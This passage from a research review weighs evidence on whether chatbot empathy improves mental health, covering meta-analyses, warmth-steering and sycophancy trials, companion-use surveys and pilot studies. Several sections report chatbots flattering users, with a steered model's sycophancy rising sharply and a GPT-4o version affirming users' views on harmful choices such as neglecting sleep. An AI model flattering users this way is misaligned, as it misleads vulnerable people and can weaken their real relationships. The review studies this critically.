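| Quality of life | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| General distress | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Programs with empathic responses did better than those without them on all six outcomes, and their effect on depression was about three times as large. The researchers tested around ten moderators on each outcome, so they would have found a few significant results by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for an advantage on all six outcomes, although those outcomes come from overlapping sets of trials.

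Empathy may not have caused the difference. Each trial randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a comparison group, but developers chose whether to make the chatbot empathic, and those who did probably took more care over the rest of the program as well. Programs that tailored their content to the user had an effect on depression of 0.44, against 0.17 for those that did not. Programs aimed directly at depression had an effect of 0.61, against 0.18 for the others. If the empathic programs were also more often tailored or designed for depression, the benefits of those features would look like benefits of empathy.

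The result for automatic reminders shows the danger of treating these differences as cause and effect. Programs that reminded people to use them had an effect on depression of 0.19, compared with 0.43 for programs that did not. If the reminders caused that difference, they would remove more than half of a treatment's benefit. The researchers suggest that interruptions and repetition may put people off. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the two sets of programs differed in other ways. The same caution should apply to the result for empathy, even though it is more welcome.

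The figure of 1.96 for specific anxieties deserves particularly little weight because it comes from two comparisons. Both used virtual reality, so they provide almost no evidence about typed sympathy.

The analysis is also limited in what it can show about today's chatbots, because its literature search ended before ChatGPT's release and it compares programs with some empathic responses to programs with none. Adding a few kind lines to a curt program may help people more than making an already warm LLM warmer.

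### Emotional responsiveness and finishing the programme

Huang and colleagues used a finer measure, in which two reviewers read the published description of each chatbot and scored six features from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A third reviewer settled disagreements. One feature was emotional responsiveness, defined as the chatbot's ability to adapt its empathic responses to the user. Huang and colleagues compared chatbots that scored at least 3.75 with those that scored 3.5 or less.

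Emotional responsiveness was associated with better adherence, measured as the proportion of people who completed the programme. For chatbots with high responsiveness scores, the odds of completing were 3.03 times those in the comparison groups (interval 1.45 to 6.36). For chatbots with low scores, the odds were 0.87 times those in the comparison groups (0.53 to 1.44). In a hypothetical trial where 70% of the comparison group completed the programme, these ratios would correspond to completion rates of about 88% with a high-scoring chatbot and 67% with a low-scoring one.

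The pattern was less clear for symptoms. The average effect on depression was 0.63 for the more responsive chatbots and 0.42 for the less responsive ones. The difference of 0.21 has an interval from roughly −0.34 to 0.76, so it could easily be due to chance. These figures are also uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.63 but its text gives 0.55.

The adherence result is plausible, as people are more likely to return to something that responds to what they say. But high scores for feedback and frequency of interaction were associated with even larger odds ratios for adherence (4.62 and 4.18). XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot with one of the highest scores for emotional responsiveness (4.75), was in the high group for all six features. Eleven trials are too few to separate the effects of the six features. The reviewers also scored descriptions of the chatbots rather than the conversations people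 had, so the scores depend on how much each paper included about empathy.

Huang's team also cites the XiaoE trial as evidence that emotional awareness predicted better outcomes. But the statistic it quotes, F(2, 145), is what one would expect from comparing three groups in that trial, which had 148 participants. A difference between the groups would show that the treatments had different results, but not that emotional awareness was the reason. The team also misreads an effect of −0.94 for the chatbot XiaoNan as a sign that infrequent interaction limits the benefit. Negative values in the team's review mean that the chatbot reduced symptoms.

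If emotional responsiveness keeps people in treatment, it could help them indirectly by getting them to do more of the exercises. The 32-trial analysis provides some support for this, because effects on depression and anxiety were larger in trials where people spent longer with the program each day. But people who spend longer with a chatbot may be enjoying its company without doing anything about their problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that engagement and symptom change may depend on different mechanisms, which fits their results.

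### Whether feeling understood comes before feeling better

Even a perfect meta-analysis of this kind would compare trials rather than individual users. Researchers need each user's rating of the chatbot and their later symptoms to find out whether users who feel most understood are more likely to recover.

Little evidence links empathy scores to recovery. Wysa's bond scores and its trial results come from different people. Therabot's alliance score is a group average, so it doesn't show whether the users with the highest scores improved most. The Kai team linked students' ratings to their symptoms, but asked for the ratings only at the end.

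The timing matters because people may rate a chatbot as more empathic once they feel better, as clients may with therapists. For example, if the student who failed her exam passed the resit, she might feel better and give the chatbot a higher score for understanding her, even if it hadn't helped.

Asking for ratings earlier helps, but people may already have started to improve after a week. Researchers should therefore measure symptoms when they ask for the rating, and test whether the rating predicts later changes in symptoms. Any link could still reflect differences between people. A naturally hopeful person may both think well of the chatbot and recover faster. Repeated measurements can reduce this problem by comparing each person's better and worse weeks, although something else that changed in a good week could still explain the result.

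People who dislike a chatbot may also drop out, which can distort the results in either direction. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people use a chatbot whose warmth has no effect on recovery. Sixty find it warm and 40 find it cold, and half of each group improve. If the 20 people who find it cold and do not improve leave before the final questionnaire, 63% of those remaining will have improved instead of 50%, and 75% will call the chatbot warm instead of 60%, so it will look warmer and more effective than it was. But coldness will appear to help, because all the remaining people who found the chatbot cold will have improved, compared with half of those who found it warm.

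If all 40 people who find the chatbot cold leave early instead, and the researchers count anyone without a final score as unimproved, the data will show improvement in half of the people who found it warm and in none of the others. Warmth will then appear to be essential, although 20 of those who left also improved. Neither this result nor the earlier one would be true, and a researcher looking only at the final data could not tell.

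Dropout on this scale is realistic. In the 32-trial analysis, 39% of people in the chatbot groups and 58% in the comparison groups dropped out, though most of these dropouts came from one very large trial that lost 83% of its participants. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people who stop using the chatbot to complete the symptom questionnaire anyway.

Any effect of chatbot empathy on symptoms may also be small. Suppose the correlation of 0.28 between human therapists' empathy and their clients' outcomes were entirely causal and applied to chatbots. A change that raised users' ratings of a chatbot's empathy by half a standard deviation would then improve symptoms by 0.14 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.28), or about 0.7 points on the PHQ-9. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Even the Kai trial had only 995 people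 across three groups.

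## Trials lasting weeks that vary the chatbot's warmth

If a chatbot's empathy helps people recover, a warm chatbot should reduce symptoms more than a cooler one that offers the same help. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to a warmer or cooler version and measuring their symptoms some weeks later. The groups then get largely the same attention and have largely the same expectations of the treatment. Random assignment also means that a difference in recovery can't arise merely because people who feel better rate their chatbot as more empathic.

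Trials that vary a chatbot's warmth test whether empathy helps more directly than trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list. But only a few teams have run them, and they mostly varied something broader than empathy or measured something other than symptoms.

### Setting the level of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, run by a team from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond with the user. Their definition covers simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

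They controlled this behaviour by steering, as Anthropic's researchers did when they added vectors to Claude's calculations to make it more "loving" or "desperate". The Anthropic team found its vectors by averaging over stories, but Kirk's team trained one on about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more likely to write relationship-seeking replies, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

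Steering replaces h, the model's internal numbers at one layer, with h + λv, where v is the vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of it is added. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. In an invented example, the student who failed her exam might get a short, formal list of options at −1. At 1, she might get a chatty message in which the chatbot claims to have failed exams too.

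Steering a model is more complicated than instructing it to be warm or cold, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot seemed rose linearly with the steering strength, λ, and the replies remained coherent.

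The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues also assigned half of the participants to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about government policy, and they gave half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten people finished the four weeks, and dropout did not differ between versions, so it is unlikely to have distorted the comparison. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and, about a month later, answered questions again.

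### Feeling understood without getting better

The table compares people who had one of the two warmer settings with people who had one of the two colder ones. The first six rows are in points on 0-to-100 scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | When participants rated it | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Before and after each conversation | +2.53 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | After each conversation | +7.40 |
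| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | Weekly | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.04 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | Start and end of the month | +5.83 |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

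Warmth made people feel more understood and slightly happier after a conversation, but it did not improve their emotional health over the month. The emotional health score combines short questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing with questions about loneliness. The 95% confidence interval for warmth's effect on this score runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which is unusually narrow. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect at either limit would be a quarter of a point.

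This is less than we would expect if the correlation of 0.28 for therapists' empathy were causal and also held for chatbots. If ratings of feeling understood have a standard deviation (SD) of about 25 points, they rose by about 0.4 SD (10.34 points), and emotional health should then have improved by about 0.12 SD. The trial's interval excludes an improvement that large.

However, that correlation comes from people in therapy, whereas Kirk's participants were members of the public, many of whom had few symptoms to reduce. In the review by Sohn and colleagues, chatbots of all kinds had an effect on depression of only 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms, so a chatbot's warmth alone is unlikely to do much more for them. Kirk's participants also used a general-purpose model with no therapy programme, so warmth could not help by persuading them to do exercises, as it might in a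 therapy chatbot.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of empathy, because relationship-seeking includes many other behaviours. A sentence that names the user's shame might help, while a joke or a made-up memory in the same reply puts the user off. Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. A benefit from empathy and harm from flattery could in principle cancel out, but it would be a coincidence if they did so this exactly.

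*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial that varied how much the chatbot agreed with users instead of how friendly it was. The 1,364 American adults in the trial either discussed personal problems with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks or had no chatbot. One version of the chatbot affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

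People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it and felt better after each session than those who used the other two. But over the three weeks, the three styles did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. The experiment is relevant to empathy as well as flattery because every reply in the neutral version went through a second step that removed validating language, and with it some expressed empathy.

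### How the appeal changes over a month

Kirk's participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Engagement ratings gradually fell for the warm chatbots and rose for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage. The lift in mood after a warm conversation also shrank. If both trends were straight lines, the warm chatbots' advantage in mood fell from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over the month.

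This is a reason to give less weight to experiments that end after one reply. It also matters for training, because developers train chatbots on people's preferences between single replies, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28.

Even at the start, engagement and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at 1, so more warmth was not always better. Five settings are too few to locate the peak precisely, but the pattern fits the suspicion that beyond some point extra warmth adds nothing or begins to grate. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

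While warm chatbots became less appealing, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in all groups. It rose slightly faster with warmer chatbots, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also came to feel less understood over the same period. Kirk's team interprets this as "wanting" no longer matching "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. The team classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less, and estimates that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

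That estimate is uncertain because it rests on one question about sadness. Since 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, part of the "wanting" may be ordinary regret that a pleasant, paid activity was ending. Patients can also be sad to finish a good course of therapy, but they have usually benefited from it, whereas the warm chatbots left people no healthier than the cold ones did.

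After a month, users of warmer chatbots also saw theirs as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14.48 points) and believed more strongly that AI is actually conscious (by 4.93 points), although most participants still doubted it. A single session had no measurable effect on this belief. The changes after a month support critics who argue that simulated empathy misleads people.

By contrast, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found lower emotional dependence with a more engaging chatbot voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants either typed to the ordinary version, spoke to one with a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive voice and more emotionally engaging wording. After adjustment for time spent,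 emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice, on a five-point scale. Loneliness was also slightly lower with the neutral and engaging voices than with text, by 0.04 and 0.03 points respectively on a four-point scale, so the engaging voice had no advantage over the neutral one in reducing loneliness.

The adjustment makes these results hard to interpret. People talked for 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 by text. If an expressive chatbot makes people dependent partly by keeping them talking, comparing people who talked for equal lengths of time hides that part of the effect. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent, but nobody assigned them to heavy use, and those whose lives were getting worse may have talked to it more. The trial had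 no group without a chatbot, and its four main outcomes did not include depression or anxiety.

### Talking about feelings or about something else

In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional matters for a month unexpectedly ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). The difference would be about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, too little for anyone to notice. But the effect is in the wrong direction for a technology that people use for comfort, and participants had at first found the emotional conversations more engaging.

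To see whether emotional conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was no different after a month of emotional conversations (0.01 SD) and somewhat better after a month of political ones (0.09 SD). They conclude that the emotional conversations were probably a missed opportunity rather than damaging. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the trials. The published interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on 0.09, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

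Debating policy may have been a welcome distraction, or may have left people feeling better informed. A month of talking about their troubles may also have made the others more aware of them, and so more likely to report them on a questionnaire. Similarly, in Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who got a daily personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (by 0.03 on the four-point scale). However, personal topics slightly lowered dependence on the chatbot in Fang's trial, while emotional topics raised reliance on it by 8.61 points in Kirk's.

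Neither trial suggests that therapists should stop asking about feelings. In therapy, conversations about feelings usually lead to something like a new way of seeing a problem or a task for the week. Kirk's participants picked a topic from a menu and chatted about it for a few minutes with a model that was not following a treatment plan.

### Empathy that users barely notice

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study that comes closer to varying only empathy. Li, Liang and colleagues built three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encourages inactive people to exercise. All three used GPT-4o and followed the same conversation plan. The non-empathetic version had instructions not to respond with empathy, and the standard version replied in the model's usual way. The empathetic version looked for cues such as "I could have done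 better" and replied with a strategy that health professionals use for that kind of cue, such as accepting the person without judgment or praising their effort.

Each participant used one version a week for six weeks, so everyone used each version twice. They reported their steps and opinions every two days. The table shows averages for the 13 people in the analysis.

| Measure | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
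|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in daily steps during the week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| "The chatbot helped me relieve stress" | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |

Most participants barely noticed the difference in empathy. In an interview afterwards, one said they "did not really care about it being empathetic", since the chatbot's job was to get them moving. However, an LLM judge using the EPITOME scheme scored the non-empathetic version clearly lower on all three components, but did not reliably separate the other two versions.

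Participants' step counts rose during weeks with the two more empathetic versions and fell slightly during weeks with the non-empathetic one. Li's team also found that participants' intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. These results suggest that warmth can influence people who are not paying attention to it. If so, asking users how empathic a chatbot is would underestimate the effect of its empathy.

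The evidence for this is very weak. None of the differences in steps was statistically significant, and the margins around the weekly changes are about 800 to 1,350 steps, several times the changes themselves. A study that compares 13 people with themselves can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 SD or more. The findings on intention and confidence were barely significant (p = 0.031 and 0.047) among many tests, and the empathetic version still had the lowest average for both. In the result most relevant to mental health, people instead reported the least stress relief from the empathetic version, though this too could be due to chance.

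The analysis leaves out 18 of the 33 people who began the study because they dropped out. Nine of the 18 (50%) had last talked to the non-empathetic version, six (33%) to the standard one and three (17%) to the empathetic one. With so few people, a split this uneven is not unusual by chance, but a real difference would matter because a coach can't help people who have stopped replying.

In the interviews, one participant liked the empathetic version when stress was manageable but found its reflective questions overwhelming when it was not. People with depression or severe anxiety may find their stress unmanageable much of the time, so a style that suits a healthy student could tire them. A larger trial could examine this possibility.

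### Loneliness and other people

A chatbot's warmth could also affect people's mental health through their relationships. Feeling understood by a chatbot might give the student the confidence to reply to her friends, or it might make replying to them seem less worthwhile.

Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence for the less hopeful outcome. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and Ibrahim's team thinks this comparison made them less satisfied with their friends. The team's statistical analysis is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the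 researchers did not separately vary how understood people felt.

In a shorter experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but it is unhelpful for someone who is avoiding friends to conclude from a chatbot conversation that they have talked about a problem enough.

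Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested whether a supportive chatbot relieves loneliness as well as an ordinary person does. In Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another randomly chosen new student, or writing a brief journal entry each day. According to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026), Sam was instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and express care.

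Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users had milder negative moods just after texting, but they ended up as lonely as the students who kept a journal. Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human students' messages, so expressed empathy does not seem to be what relieves loneliness.

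The human partners had other advantages. Students could comfort them in return, and expressed far more empathy towards them than towards Sam. They could also arrange to meet, and a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Petrova notes that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have given them an early advantage, and that most participants were not very lonely. The experiment shows that Sam's warm words were not enough to match a person, but it can't show whether a colder Sam would have done worse.

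The same applies to an experiment that removed AI altogether. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users became less lonely during two weeks without it.

### The missing trial

None of these trials tested whether empathy makes a treatment work better for people who are ill. The nearest model for such a trial is *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues), which varied a chatbot's presentation while keeping the treatment the same. It gave 209 students the same CBT modules for two weeks, presented by a virtual coach. The coach came in four versions, with or without questions that students could answer aloud, and with or without movement and facial expressions. Each feature was present for half of the students.

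Depression scores fell from 6.35 to 5.5 on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts), and neither conversation nor animation significantly affected this change. But people again preferred one version. They found the app much more pleasant to use with animation, which raised the score for ease of use and satisfaction from 23.35 to 39.91.

Six and colleagues did not vary empathy, and their trial could have missed a modest effect. Comparing two halves of 209 people leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.27 SD, or somewhat less after allowing for starting scores. The analysis also left out anyone who completed fewer than two modules, so it would not detect a benefit from keeping people in treatment. Many students complained that the coach's voice was robotic, which may have made the conversational version less effective. The number of depressed students is also unclear,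 because the tables list 46 in total but the text reports 55 among just those who designed the coach to look like themselves.

A better trial would enrol people diagnosed with depression or an anxiety disorder and give them all the same therapy programme from the same LLM, with identical exercises, number of sessions, advice and safety rules. Only the empathic sentences would differ. For example, both versions might ask the student to text one friend before Thursday. The empathic version would first say that she seems ashamed and that hiding is a natural response to shame, while the plain version would politely explain why the task is useful, at about the same length. A third version could say that her news is upsetting to hear. Comparing it with the empathic version would test whether expressing shared feeling adds anything to expressing understanding, since Kirk's vector did not clearly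 separate the two.

The researchers would need to check that they had changed empathy and little else. Coders could score a sample of conversations for warmth and for agreement, and patients could say after each of the first few sessions how well understood they felt. Both checks matter because, as the coaching study shows, users may not notice a difference that is obvious to coders. Measuring symptoms after the same sessions would show whether any improvement came before patients felt understood.

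Symptoms should be the main outcome. Interviewers who don't know which version of the chatbot each patient had should score them before treatment, at the end, and three and six months later. The team would have to follow up everyone, including people who stop using the chatbot, because empathy's main effect may be to keep patients in treatment.

The greatest obstacle is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, a two-group trial needs about 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people in each group. A difference of 0.2 requires about 390 per group, and smaller differences require more. Kirk's team recruited more than 2,000 people, so recruiting enough participants is feasible, although patients are harder to find than members of an online panel and need clinicians on call. The ethical objection to assigning patients to cold therapists would be weaker here, because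 the plain version of the chatbot would be courteous and deliver a full course of treatment, and nobody yet knows whether its patients would be worse off.

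## Surveys, follow-up studies and uncontrolled pilots of real users

Most of the trials described so far gave people a chatbot and told them how often to use it. Many other people have chosen a chatbot for themselves, and some have confided in it for years. Researchers survey these users, follow them over time and read what they post online. Companies also run pilots with no comparison group.

### Who turns to chatbots for support

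*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey by Dorit Hadar Shoval in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those in severe distress, almost half had. A preprint with matching figures, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, gives the shares as 29.3% and 47.0% in a sample of 584. Everyone in the sample used generative AI, so the share among all adults must be lower. The figures also don't separate people who tried it once from people who use it regularly for support.

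Distress was the main predictor of use. At the same level of distress, people who tend to avoid closeness were less likely to seek support from AI. This is a little surprising if chatbots are seen as a way to avoid intimacy.

Surveys of younger people find lower shares but a similar pattern. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* reports that 18% of surveyed American college students had used AI for their mental health, and that those with more severe symptoms were more likely to have done so. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reports a share of almost one in five among adolescents. Bernaerts (2026) found that people who use ChatGPT for social and emotional support are often already familiar with professional help.

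Because distressed people seek out chatbots, users will on average have worse mental health than non-users even if chatbots have no effect. Any study that compares the two groups has to account for this difference.

### What users say helps them

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). People who use chatbots tend to view them more favorably. Dolan (2025), in *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an “emotional sanctuary”*, describes interviews in which many users said chatbots gave them a safe place for their feelings and insightful guidance.

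For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. Users mentioned availability and the absence of judgment together, and one man most appreciated that his chatbot "responds instantly and never judges". Others described something closer to empathy, such as the feeling that "at least someone values [you]". Another use was practical. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he had a chatbot play a character like her to rehearse what to say. Users mostly described privacy as a worry, and the same man checked whether anyone could trace his conversations to his account.

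Interviewees also complained about the chatbots' empathy. Some replies seemed generic or robotic, and one chatbot advised a lonely man to reach out to people when he had nobody to contact.

These accounts don't show which reasons mattered most. A person who opens an app at three in the morning and gets a kind reply can't tell whether the kindness or the app's availability at that hour mattered more. Yuan's team also recruited through online communities devoted to AI companions, where people who tried one and gave up are unlikely to be found.

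### Two pilots without a comparison group

Ash is a purpose-built chatbot trained partly on transcripts from mental health care. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 American adults who answered advertisements and scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7. Their average PHQ-9 score was 15.5 at the start, 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten (d = 0.93). Their average anxiety score fell from 13.1 to 9.4. Two of the four authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, a third holds advisory shares in it, and the fourth received some funding from the company.

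The other pilot comes from Spring Health, a mental health company. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026), 125 people used an early prototype for two weeks and could earn up to $275 for taking part. Among those with at least mild depression, PHQ-8 scores fell from 10.14 to 8.84 (g = 0.32). Anxiety fell by about as much. Users found the chatbot easy to open up to and often validating, but also repetitive. Only about 40% agreed that its replies helped their mental health.

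These scores would probably have fallen somewhat even without a chatbot, because both studies selected people for their high scores. Symptoms fluctuate, so many people selected this way will be in a bad spell when they join, and their next scores will on average be closer to their usual level. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Suppose 300 people apply to a pilot that requires a PHQ-9 score of at least 10. Of these, 200 usually score 8 and 100 usually score 14. Everyone scores 4 points above their usual level in a bad fortnight and 4 points below it in a good one. Half of each group apply in a bad fortnight and half in a good one. The pilot turns away the 100 people who usually score 8 but apply in a good fortnight, because they score only 4.

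| Usual score | Fortnight when they apply | People admitted | Score at entry | Average score six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bad | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | Bad | 50 | 18 | 14 |
| 14 | Good | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Everyone admitted | | 200 | 13 | 11 |

Six weeks later, good and bad fortnights are again equally common, so each group averages its usual score. The overall average has fallen by 2 points although nobody's underlying condition has changed.

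Natural recovery can lower the average further. If 40 of the 200 recover from an episode of depression and their usual score drops by 5 points, the average falls by another point, to 10. The standard deviation at entry is 3, partly because the threshold excluded low scores. The pilot could therefore report a standardized effect of 1.0 even if the chatbot did nothing.

Regression to the mean also makes the most severely ill people appear to benefit most. In the example, people who enter at 18 drop by 4 points and people who enter at 10 rise by 4. The Spring Health pilot showed this pattern, with a predicted improvement of 0.29 standard deviations for someone starting at 10 and 0.84 for someone starting at 15. Graupensperger takes it as a sign that the prototype could help people with more severe symptoms. That may be right, since randomised trials also show larger effects in clinical samples,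 but the pilot would probably have shown the pattern from regression to the mean alone.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that Ash's results exceed what recovery or a placebo would produce. One of their benchmarks is a 16% improvement in the control groups of therapy trials. For people who start at 15.5, that would be about 2.5 points, close to the 2.63 points by which Therabot's waiting-list group improved in four weeks. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the 4.7-point fall among Ash's users at six weeks might have happened without it. The remaining 2.2 points or so would still be a respectable improvement, but that estimate relies on comparison groups from other studies. In addition, 36% of Ash's users were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were in therapy, either of which could have contributed. Only 160 of the 305 users answered the final questionnaire.

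### Early impressions and later symptoms

Both pilots asked people early on what they thought of the chatbot and measured their symptoms later. This makes the pilots more useful for studying how early opinions relate to later symptoms, which most trials have neglected.

Ash's users rated their working alliance with it after two weeks, and those who gave higher ratings had lower depression scores at week six. Alliance accounted for about 9% of the variation, or a correlation of 0.3, close to the 0.28 found in human therapy. However, some users were already improving quickly by week two, which may have raised their opinion of Ash.

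Spring Health asked users for their impressions straight after they first used the chatbot, when they had had little time to improve. People improved more over the two weeks if they felt that the chatbot understood their concerns and needs (a correlation of 0.22), found it professional (0.25) or found its replies personalised (0.29). Feeling heard or validated was strongly linked with alliance a week into the study, but had no significant link with improvement.

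With a little over a hundred people and seven impressions to test, the study can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.22 from a slightly smaller one that misses significance. It therefore doesn't establish that being understood helps while being validated is only pleasant, although that conclusion would fit the evidence that therapists' empathic reflections by themselves do little.

### Companion use and wellbeing over a year

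The longest studies concern companion chatbots, and their results are less positive. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Character.AI users. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the survey found lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from their companions. Because the survey measured everything once, it can't show whether the lower wellbeing or the support-seeking came first.

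*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing, by 0.08 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of use (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14).

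Multiplying the last two coefficients gives the part of the link between companion use and wellbeing that runs through time with people, about −0.02. That is only about a quarter to a third of the total link of −0.08, although the paper's abstract says that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. Three of the wellbeing questionnaire's six items cover loneliness, belonging and social support, so some connection with time spent among people is almost guaranteed.

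Adjusting for earlier wellbeing accounts for people who were already unhappy when the study began, but not for what happened during the year, because the team measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone whose closest friend moved away that year might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it. Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later (−0.03, from −0.13 to 0.06), but this estimate holds later use constant, so it excludes any harm from continued use. When Zhang and colleagues replaced later use with simulated mixtures of earlier and later use, the link stayed negative but weakened as earlier use got more weight. That could mean only recent use does harm, or that unhappiness leads to use.

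Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had a better design for testing whether social chatbot use predicted loneliness or loneliness predicted chatbot use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries up to four times in a year and tested whether a change in either one preceded a change in the other. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 26% to 30% of participants at each survey had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions.

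People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness, which comes from a single question in an exploratory analysis.

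### Replika users on Reddit

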